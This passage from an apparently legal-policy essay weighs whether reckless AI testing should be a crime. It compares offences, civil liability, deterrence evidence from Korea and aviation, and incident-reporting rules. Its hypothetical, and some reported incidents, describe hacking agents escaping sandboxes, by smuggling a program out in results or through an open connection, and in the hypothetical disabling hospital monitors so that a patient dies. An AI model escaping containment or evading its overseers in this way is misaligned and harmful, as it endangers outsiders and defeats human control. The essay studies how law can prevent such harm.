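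Suppose two organisations test equally capable hacking agents. A five-person university group uses six old computers in a locked room. A large developer uses a cloud sandbox and has a 90-page safety case. In each case, the agent escapes and switches off the monitors on a hospital ward, and a patient dies. The university's agent escapes by hiding a program in its results, which a student carries to another computer on a memory stick. The developer's agent escapes through a connection to a server that supplies software.

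| Criterion | University group | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No network; staff scan the memory stick, but the program exploits a flaw nobody knew about | An open connection that the test does not need |
| Stages | Starts with a weak agent and studies the results before using a stronger one | Uses its strongest agent from the first run |
| Supervision | A trained researcher watches and can cut the power | The night engineer needs a manager's permission to stop |
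| Stopping rule | Any attempt to leave the assigned folder ends the run | "Significant" anomalies end the run, but nobody has defined them |
| Warnings | Finds the cause of two alarms before restarting | An agent reached the internet last week; the manager postponed the repair |
| Independent review | A security expert from another university reads the plan and asks for changes | Executives who want the results approve the plan in 20 minutes |
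| Records | Two pages that name the leader and the risks she accepted | The manager signs for "possible access to third-party systems" |
| Notice | Calls the hospital within an hour of finding out | Tells the hospital after four days, once lawyers have approved the wording |

The harm from the university's test is probably an accident. A claimant could argue that the group should have copied the results by hand instead of using a memory stick, and might win damages if that was practical. A German prosecutor might investigate the same point, since causing a death through ordinary negligence is a crime in Germany. An American or English jury would be very unlikely to find the group grossly negligent.

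The developer was clearly negligent in the civil sense, and its manager could face a charge of criminal negligence. He knew that an agent had reached the internet, knew what it could do, and left open a connection that the test did not need. His signature proves that he knew of a danger to other people's computers. For reckless manslaughter, the prosecution would also have to prove that he knew of a danger to life, which would be much easier if the record had mentioned hospitals. The four-day delay did not kill this patient, but it could lead to a separate charge if others died while the hospital was still unaware.

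If the developer's agent had only copied the hospital's files, every entry in its column could be the same, but the manager would probably not have committed a crime under the main American hacking law.

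## Should reckless AI development be a separate crime?

The manager whose agent copied a hospital's files would not be guilty under the main American hacking law, because he never meant the agent to break into the hospital's systems. A legislature could close that gap, and there is a good case for one narrow offence: recklessly running a test that endangers other people's lives or computer systems. Most of the offences that lawyers and politicians have proposed would either fail to cover such tests or punish much more than recklessness.

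### Failing to prevent harm

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a new corporate offence in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

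The model is section 199 of Britain's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. The section took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Dechert's *The UK’s New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025). A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other person working for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The only penalty is a fine. An organisation generally counts as large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees.

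Section 199 applies only if somebody has committed fraud. An AI system can't commit a crime, so Slabe's main change is to require harm instead. Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's proposal because a court would not have to find a guilty mind in software and would take into account the quality of the company's safeguards.

In the laboratory example, the company should have a defence if its agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, because it had tested the sandbox and limited what the agent could do. It would probably be guilty if the director forgot to install the published fix, although a company with a good system for installing fixes might escape conviction if one employee failed to follow it. Slabe describes the offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The offence does not require a gross deviation, so a slip that would normally lead only to damages in England or the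 United States would become a crime, as it can be in Germany. The director could not face this charge, even if she had read the logs and run the test anyway.

The harm threshold is the hardest part to write. Slabe accepts that the damage in July was contained, so a threshold of several deaths or a huge financial loss would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. A threshold of a few thousand dollars would include many ordinary software failures. A better law would define the harm by its kind, such as any serious intrusion into an outsider's computer.

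The words "developed and deployed" also need revision. A company that runs another developer's published model has not developed it, and a model still in training has arguably not been deployed. The agent that got a message out to a chatbot in September was still in training. A statute meant for AI experiments should name training and testing explicitly.

Some people would go further and remove the defence. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, suggests treating whatever an AI system does as the act of the company that deployed it, in criminal as well as civil law. One reader replied that if your dog bites somebody, you should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat you as if you had bitten them yourself. That distinction seems right. American courts accept crimes without fault mainly where the penalties are modest, as under the responsible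 corporate officer doctrine. Slabe argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

### Releasing a dangerous system

Canada considered making it a crime to release an AI system recklessly. Section 39 of its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3* (2022), would have applied to anyone who made an AI system available for use knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to an individual or substantial damage to an individual's property, or being reckless as to whether it was. The offence also required that the harm or damage occur. A person could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day, and a company could have been fined up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. According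 to KYE Protocol's *AIDA*, the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Section 39 required real fault and left the burden of proof with the prosecution. But a laboratory that runs an agent on its own machines may not have made it available for use, so the section would probably not cover even the director who read the logs. It would not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because it protected individuals and Hugging Face is a company.

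The word "likely" could make the crime too narrow or too broad. If it means more probable than not, a 1% chance of killing 50 people would not count, although that risk is very serious. If a court instead adds up the risk to all users, the developer of any popular chatbot knows that its product is likely to contribute to serious harm to somebody, just as every large carmaker knows this about its cars. An ordinary business would then be protected only by the words "without lawful excuse", which the bill did not define.

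The bill's regulatory offences would have suited laboratories better. A company that designed or developed a "high-impact" system would have had to set up measures to identify and reduce its risks, and check that those measures worked. Breaking these rules would have been an offence even if nobody was harmed, with a fine of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, though the company could have defended itself by proving due diligence. If the government had classed hacking agents as high-impact, the open internet connection could have been enough for a charge.

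### Misleading the regulator

Under section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that has or is seeking approval for self-driving cars commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information the law requires. Cruise misled the American regulator in this way. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison.

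Section 25 adds a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The prosecution must show that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then happened. It does not have to show that the government would have acted on the information, which was the weak point in Judge Kusano's argument about the unreported tsunami estimate. Under section 25, the defendant has to prove that its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

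The Act also makes it easier to hold an individual responsible in a large company. The company nominates a person to be responsible for the information, much as an engineer takes responsibility for a design by sealing it. That person is guilty along with the company unless he or she proves that all reasonable precautions were in place. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

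These offences were not in force when the Act became law, and the British government has been aiming to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

If a similar law covered AI laboratories and required them to report escapes, the company in our example could be guilty because the logs of the earlier escape were left unreported in the director's inbox. It would face the more serious charge once the patient died. But a director who sent the logs to the regulator and then ran the test anyway would not have committed this kind of offence, so rules about conduct are needed as well as rules about information.

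France reallocated blame for driving. Since 2021 its road code has provided that a driver is not criminally responsible for driving offences while an approved automated system is in control under its conditions of use. The manufacturer is criminally responsible for unintentional deaths and injuries during that time if it was at fault. This protects customers from being blamed for a machine's driving, though they must still be ready to take over when the car signals. The rule would do little for a safety driver like Vasquez, whose job was to watch an unapproved prototype. It would add nothing in the laboratory example, where there is no driver to shift blame from.

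### Endangerment without a victim

General endangerment offences cover risks of death and serious injury to people, but not risks to computers and data. A new offence could cover both kinds of risk without requiring a victim.

A separate crime might punish anyone who trains or tests an AI system while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the system will kill or seriously injure someone, or enter outsiders' computers without permission and do serious damage there. Taking the risk would also have to be a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding developer. No legislature appears to have considered exactly this offence, but most of this wording comes from the Model Penal Code.

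Singapore has come closest to making reckless AI development a separate crime. In 2018 a committee reviewing its penal code drafted an offence for people who rashly or negligently create a danger to life or safety by making, altering or using a computer program. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a fine of 5,000 Singapore dollars. The committee also drafted an offence for people who have a program under their care and knowingly fail to take reasonable steps against hurt, injury, danger or "annoyance to the public", which could cover a lot of ordinary software. The committee worried that legislating first might drive AI companies away, and advised the government to keep studying the question. Singapore does not appear to have enacted either draft.

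Under the narrower offence suggested here, the reckless director would be guilty as soon as she let the test run, even if it put only the bookseller's customer files at risk, provided the likely damage was serious. The director who forgot the software fix would not be guilty, and neither would the one who never opened her logs. Excluding the director who never opened her logs is debatable because her carelessness was gross, but criminal punishment for failing to notice a danger seems too harsh when nobody was killed or injured. She would still face a homicide charge if the patient died.

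For companies, the statute could borrow the test in Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which would cover a laboratory where ten managers had each been slightly careless but nobody had been reckless.

The individual offence would remove the main legal obstacle to prosecuting a test like OpenAI's, because prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the break-in. They would still need evidence that someone with authority over the test understood the danger to outsiders.

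The main difficulty with punishing danger alone is proving how great the danger was. One expert might put the chance of an escape at 5% and another at 0.1%, and the jury would have no accident as evidence of the risk. A prosecutor would need evidence such as an earlier escape from the same sandbox, or an internal estimate that the manager had read. Requiring a senior prosecutor to approve every charge would also discourage weak cases.

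### Banning the system itself

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make some AI systems illegal no matter how carefully a developer tested them. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines "artificial superintelligence" as including a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The term also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

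The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new federal department had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

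Under this bill, a director's guilt would depend little on whether the laboratory had closed its internet connection. If the agent came from a model above the limit, a director who developed it further during the pause could be guilty of a crime even if she had sealed the sandbox perfectly. But a director who knowingly endangered the hospital would commit no offence under the bill if the model was below the limit and not superintelligent.

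A ban makes sense if no precaution would be good enough. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and few people think a private company should be allowed to build one, even carefully. Nobody could prosecute a developer after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system, so the law would have to intervene earlier. Measuring the computing used in training is also easier than judging whether a sandbox was reasonable.

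The definition of superintelligence is much less clear. A prosecutor could argue that the best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, while a developer could point to tasks the models still do badly. Federal courts usually presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal, but a developer may learn what a model can do only after building it. A clearer statute would forbid particular steps, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation without a licence, and require proof that the defendant knew it was taking them.

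*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove | Who can face charges | Is harm necessary? | Defence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe's proposal) | The AI system caused enough harm, and the company developed and deployed it | Companies | Yes | Company proves reasonable precautions and due diligence | A fine under the British model; possibly supervision or withdrawal of the AI model |
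| Reckless release (Canadian bill, lapsed) | Knowledge or recklessness that serious harm was likely | People and companies | Yes | Lawful excuse | Under five years in prison; C$25 million or 5% of revenue for companies |
| False or withheld safety information (British Act, awaiting implementation) | Information was false, misleading or missing, and mattered to safety | Companies, a nominated individual, and managers who consented | No, but death or serious injury raises the penalty | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Five years in prison, or 14 after death or serious injury |
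| Reckless endangerment (no bill) | Awareness of a substantial, unjustifiable risk, and a gross deviation | People and companies | No | None necessary, because the prosecution must prove that the risk was unjustifiable | For the legislature to decide |
| Prohibition (American bill, not enacted) | Work on a banned or paused system | People and companies | No | Careful testing is no defence | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |

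### Making developers pay instead

A legislature could leave criminal law unchanged and make developers pay for accidents even when they were careful. Slabe notes that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, for which owners have long been strictly liable. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares it to blasting with dynamite, where some debris may land in the wrong place no matter how careful the crew is. Under strict liability, the patient's family in the laboratory example would win compensation even if the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw, and no jury would have to decide what counts as a proper sandbox. The bookseller would have a harder case because, as Porcaro concedes, courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical injury and damage.

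The Future of Life Institute has turned the idea into a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or use a contract to shift liability to its business customers. The bill covers training as well as release, so it would apply if a model escaped from a test and caused such harm. But one patient's death is far below the threshold, so her family would still have to prove negligence.

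Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Weil would address this with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a kind of test has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which no company could pay for. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected cost of each test. Since only one test in a hundred leads to the smaller accident, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each such accident. That is a thousand times the compensation, far above what the US Supreme Court usually accepts. A legislature would probably have to require insurance, or charge the developer before the test, to get the same effect.

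Private claims also depend on a victim who wants to sue. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was sensible for a smaller company that relies on the rest of the industry, but it meant that no court judged OpenAI's conduct. State attorneys general can partly make up for this by bringing their own civil cases, as California has done.

An Illinois bill would move in the opposite direction. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property, and must involve either weapons of mass destruction or autonomous AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. To be protected, the developer would generally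 have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and it does not appear to have passed.

The bill would give developers a reason to publish their safety plans and spare them ruinous claims over honest mistakes. But it would make the victims of the worst disasters prove the kind of fault that Illinois requires for involuntary manslaughter. It is hard to see why a developer should owe less care as the possible harm grows. If the director's unread logs led to 99 deaths, the families could sue for negligence, but with one more death they might get nothing, because she was not aware of the danger.

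This protection might not cover an internal test, because its conditions assume that the developer has released the model. The bill waives those conditions if the developer does not foresee a material difference between the model and one it has already evaluated, so an agent built on an older model could still qualify.

### Vagueness, proof and innovation

An offence based on "reasonable precautions" may seem too vague for criminal law, especially when the industry has not agreed on what those precautions are. The British fraud offence partly solves this problem by requiring the government to publish guidance. The Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA* describes procedures a large organisation can use. A legislature could require similar guidance for AI tests and delay the offence until it was ready. It could also let developers ask a regulator to approve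 a test plan, and protect those who followed the approved plan and had told the regulator the truth.

A more serious objection to Slabe's design is that it reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 45% chance that the laboratory's precautions were reasonable. If the prosecution had to prove they were unreasonable, the jury would have to acquit, but under Slabe's offence it would have to convict.

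The usual reply is that the company has the evidence and knows best what precautions it took. British law already makes employers prove that they did everything reasonably practicable for safety, and the English courts have upheld that rule. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court also allowed a state to make the defendant prove a defence, as long as the prosecution still proves every element of the crime.

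That reply works better for section 199 than for AI. Under section 199, the prosecution must prove that somebody committed fraud before the company has to explain itself. Under Slabe's offence, the prosecution might prove only that an AI system caused an accident. Slabe's closest American example is TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea over its failures to guard against money laundering, but that plea came under a law that requires a wilful failure.

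A fairer version would require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, then leave the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. If legislators keep the full reversal of the burden of proof, they should limit the punishment to fines and supervision, and not apply the reversal to people who could go to prison.

Developers will also object that a new crime would slow useful research or drive it abroad. Slabe replies that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about. That is too optimistic. Until someone can say exactly what a responsible laboratory does, even a careful developer might cancel a safe test on its lawyers' advice. Requiring recklessness reduces this problem a good deal. A developer could be convicted only if it saw a serious danger to outsiders and went ahead without a good reason, and the research this deterred would seldom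 be worth doing.

Limiting the offence to large companies, as section 199 does, would protect students and small research groups from prosecution, but a small company with a powerful hacking agent can also endanger a hospital. A limit based on training compute would become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. The statute could instead apply to any system that its developer knows can break into well-defended computers, regardless of who runs it or how much it cost to train.

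## Does the threat of prosecution make testing safer?

Fear of prison might lead a manager to postpone a dangerous test, but it might also lead an engineer not to record that the last test went wrong. Researchers have looked for both effects in workplaces, aviation and medicine, but there is hardly any evidence yet from AI laboratories. The evidence that prosecution discourages people from reporting mistakes is somewhat better than the evidence that it makes them more careful, though neither is strong.

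### South Korea's law on bosses

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) is probably the best test of deterrence. Business owners and senior managers face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won if someone dies because they neglected their safety duties. When the Act took effect in January 2022, it covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects above 5 billion won, so researchers could compare these with smaller businesses and projects.

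In a 2026 article in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, Park, Woo and Lee used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 to compare changes in injury, disease and death rates at businesses the Act covered with changes at those it did not. They found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Disease rates in construction fell significantly, but many occupational diseases take years to develop, so it is hard to attribute the fall to two years of enforcement.

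The Act could still have had a modest benefit. Deaths at work are rare enough that two years of data could easily fail to show it, and small firms may differ from large ones in other ways. Comparing the years before and after the Act would be less reliable, because the rate of fatal accidents was already falling. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that it fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021.

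The later figures are mixed. The Korea Times (2025) reports 510 deaths in the first nine months of 2022, then 459, 443 and 457 in the same months of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Some analysts partly credited the Act for the fall in 2023, but the government did not endorse that view, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Deaths reached a record low of 113 in the first quarter of 2026, but those in manufacturing rose by 79% (Kim, 2026).

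The results may be weak partly because few managers expect a conviction. Courts had issued only 31 rulings under the Act by January 2025, none against a company with 1,000 or more employees, according to The Asia Business Daily. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does.

The Act did change companies' safety paperwork. The share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023. But The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes safety staff who spent their time on records that would protect executives after an accident.

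Park and Hahn (2024) use game theory to offer another explanation in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* Tougher liability for managers doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because accidents also depend on how much control managers have over their workers. A building firm's president can't make every worker clip on a harness, but the director of an AI laboratory can close an internet connection herself, so the threat of prosecution might work better on her.

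Britain's corporate manslaughter law provides even less evidence. It has produced only a few dozen convictions since 2008, mostly of small and medium-sized companies, and nobody appears to have isolated its effect on deaths.

The evidence for inspections is stronger. California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In 2012 the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. The inspected businesses had about 9% fewer injuries. Legal pressure can therefore make work safer, but these inspectors could act before anyone died and without proving a crime.

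### Why aviation protects honest mistakes

Aviation regulators need to hear about near misses, because crashes are too rare to reveal every danger. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly hit the same hill six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. The crash led to the first national reporting system in the United States.

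People report their own mistakes more readily if doing so will not end their careers. GAIN Working Group E, an international group that included airlines, regulators and unions, advocates a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but know that sabotage, drug abuse and recklessness remain punishable. One test is whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing, in which case blaming the individual is pointless.

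It is harder to say whether the threat of prosecution deters negligence. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought that the threat of punishment gave people "an additional motive to take care before acting". Critics answer that nobody can be deterred from taking a risk they haven't noticed. The drafters seem right about decisions a director can plan, such as whether to read last week's logs, but the critics are right about a controller who misreads a screen in a busy minute. The working group treats recklessness and gross negligence as the same thing, but English law does not, so it is unclear whether a just culture would protect a director who never opened her logs.

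### The Danish reform

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the authority. Publicity alone seems to have discouraged people from reporting incidents.

In 2001, Denmark's parliament required pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report incidents, and those who did not could be fined. In return, nobody could punish them for what they reported within 72 hours, and revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions, which include accidents, sabotage, substance abuse and gross negligence.

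Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the reform and 980 in the first year after it. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the new rules also required reports of many lesser problems, such as radio failures. All 15 earlier reports were about aircraft coming too close together. Controllers filed 40 to 50 such reports in the first year after the reform, about three times as many. Pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

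These figures can't separate the effect of immunity from the effect of the new duty to report. They also count reports, and more reports do not necessarily mean safer flights. Some evidence suggests that the authority used the reports well. They showed that private pilots kept entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, so the authority ran a safety campaign. Recorded cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006.

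### When prosecution reduced reporting

The clearest case comes from the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta airliner was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then filed half as many incident reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon, and the head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it."

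The figure comes from the controllers' employer, which had an interest in opposing prosecutions, and a fall in one country could have other causes. FlightGlobal reports that a safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said he had not seen a similar fall across Europe. It also reports that Eurocontrol later found air traffic safety had improved in every respect except reporting. Poor reporting did not stop the other improvements, though better reporting might have added to them.

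Some doctors have had the same fear. In 2015 an English jury convicted a trainee paediatrician, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections on her mistakes, taken from her training file. Her defence organisation said the jury never saw the file, but some doctors still said they would stop writing such notes honestly. Since 2004, Denmark has protected hospital staff who report mistakes. *Reporting culture and learning from adverse patient events*, by Norway's health investigators, Ukom, describes freedom from the fear of sanctions as a condition for good reporting.

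In *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, the psychologist Patrick Hudson says there is no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. Pilots already have strong reasons to be careful, since they usually die in their own crashes. An executive who orders an AI test from an office does not share the danger in that way. The case for protecting reports is therefore stronger for the engineer who notices an escape than for the executive who then decides to carry on.

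### What investigators can keep from a court

Reporting rules cover near misses, but safety investigators also need witnesses to speak freely after a crash, when the police want the same evidence. Under the international rules for air accidents, an investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Under those rules, countries should keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of criminal trials unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

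An English court had to weigh the needs of a criminal investigation against those of a safety investigation after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham Airshow in 2015, killing 11 people. The police asked for the cockpit film and for what the pilot had told accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court released the film but not the statements, reasoning that pilots would be less willing to talk to investigators if the police could use their answers. Prosecutors still charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

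The same division could work for an AI escape. Prosecutors could have the logs, which exist whether or not anyone cooperates, while engineers' statements to a safety investigator stayed out of court. European aviation law also denies protection to a reporter who seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility, a standard close to gross negligence in English law.

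### Paying a price for knowledge

AI developers can avoid learning about a danger even more easily than airlines can, because they often decide whether anyone looks for it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that liability after an accident can discourage them from looking. If a test reveals a danger, future claimants can use the results as evidence of what the model can do and what the company knew. Evidence of what the company knew can lead to punitive damages.

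Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can force them to test and disclose. AI developers face far fewer such rules. They also employ most of the people who understand the most advanced models, and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law is discouraging research that society depends on.

Liability can also distort the choice of how to release a model, because publishing the weights is riskier but can make the developer harder to sue. When a criminal uses a model on the developer's own servers, the logs may be enough to identify it, but if the developer has published the weights, a victim may never be able to prove whose model it was.

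Ramakrishnan is writing about civil claims, but the argument is stronger for criminal charges, because a report that costs a company money might send its author to prison. A good reply is that liability can also encourage testing. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks negligence law can have this effect on AI companies, as it has in computer security. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough safety records can reduce liability.

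Both effects are plausible, and they probably apply to different tests. The threat of prosecution gives a developer good reason to run the tests that everyone expects, since a jury would ask why it had not, but much less reason to look for dangers that nobody else has thought of, where its knowledge matters most.

Other developers could draw mixed lessons from OpenAI's recent experience. After it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama subpoenaed its records and California sued it. A rival's lawyer might conclude that saying less would have been safer, but silence would have been very risky because Hugging Face had already announced the hack and told the FBI. Two days after California sued, OpenAI still published an account of how another model had reached the internet in September. That is some evidence against a chilling effect, although nobody outside the companies can count the incidents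 they don't disclose.

Alabama's demand for the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern is more worrying, because an engineer who expects to appear on such a list may raise the next concern in conversation rather than in writing. Investigators have a legitimate reason to ask, but the state could get most of what it needs by requesting the warnings first, and names only where it has to prove who received them.

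### Making disclosure the cheaper choice

Whether a company discloses an escape depends partly on what silence would cost. Suppose the penalty for an escape is $100 million and outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out. Silence then has an expected cost of $30 million, so a company that thinks only about money will disclose only if disclosure cuts the penalty by more than 70%. If the law doubles the penalty for companies that conceal an escape, the expected cost of silence rises to $60 million, and a reduction of just over 40% is enough. Leniency for companies that disclose and harsher penalties for those that conceal therefore work best together.

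American competition law offers an encouraging precedent for leniency. In 1993 the Justice Department promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. If only one laboratory knows about an escape, it has no rival to fear, so leniency would work less well unless employees could safely report the escape themselves.

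Leniency also does nothing about a company that does not look for problems. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that harmed someone pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. New Zealand's aviation rules are more direct, requiring the aircraft's owner or the organisation involved to investigate a serious incident and report the causes within 90 days.

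Protected reporting fills the remaining gap because it covers individual engineers. The Danish model would suit AI laboratories if the reports went to a body that does not prosecute, as American pilots' reports go to NASA. The protection should cover what an employee says in a report, not everything the company did. Otherwise a company could escape punishment for a reckless test by reporting it within 72 hours. The protection should also not extend to an executive who reads the report and restarts the test unchanged.

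### When punishment would come too late

All these remedies assume that the developer will still exist to be punished and will care about the penalty. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures, assuming the developer must pay for any damage up to the value of its assets.

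| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected damage to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a better incentive than strict liability, because a developer that takes enough care escapes liability. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it over the basic one, because it would cost $50 million instead of $60 million. But the developer still wouldn't choose the comprehensive programme, because it would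 not spend $200 million to avoid a liability that costs it at most $100 million on average.

Prison could fill some of this gap, since a director can't escape it by letting the company go bankrupt. But the threat deters her only if she believes a court will convict her, and people who expect their test to succeed seldom believe that. The threat may also weaken after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin over one disaster has a reason to gamble on another risky project that might save it. A director who already expects a long sentence has a similar reason to run another risky test.

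Even if the courts survived a catastrophe, a conviction would come too late to protect anyone from it, and there might be no later tests to make safer. An endangerment offence would let prosecutors act after a near miss, but only if someone discovered the near miss.

For risks of that size, Ramakrishnan favours rules that apply before the harm. Developers would have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, and officials or independent experts would have the power to check. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In the new article, Ramakrishnan says they are now emerging.

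The nuclear industry combines advance checks with liability. American nuclear power stations need a licence and undergo inspections, while the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar limit in return for certification. That would be a bad trade if developers could get certified through paperwork alone, because the limit would reduce their losses without reducing the harm from an accident.

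Inspectors can also miss things, especially if the company understands its models better than they do. They would need to talk to the engineers who run the tests, and those engineers would need to know that honest answers about a model's escape would not be used to prosecute them.
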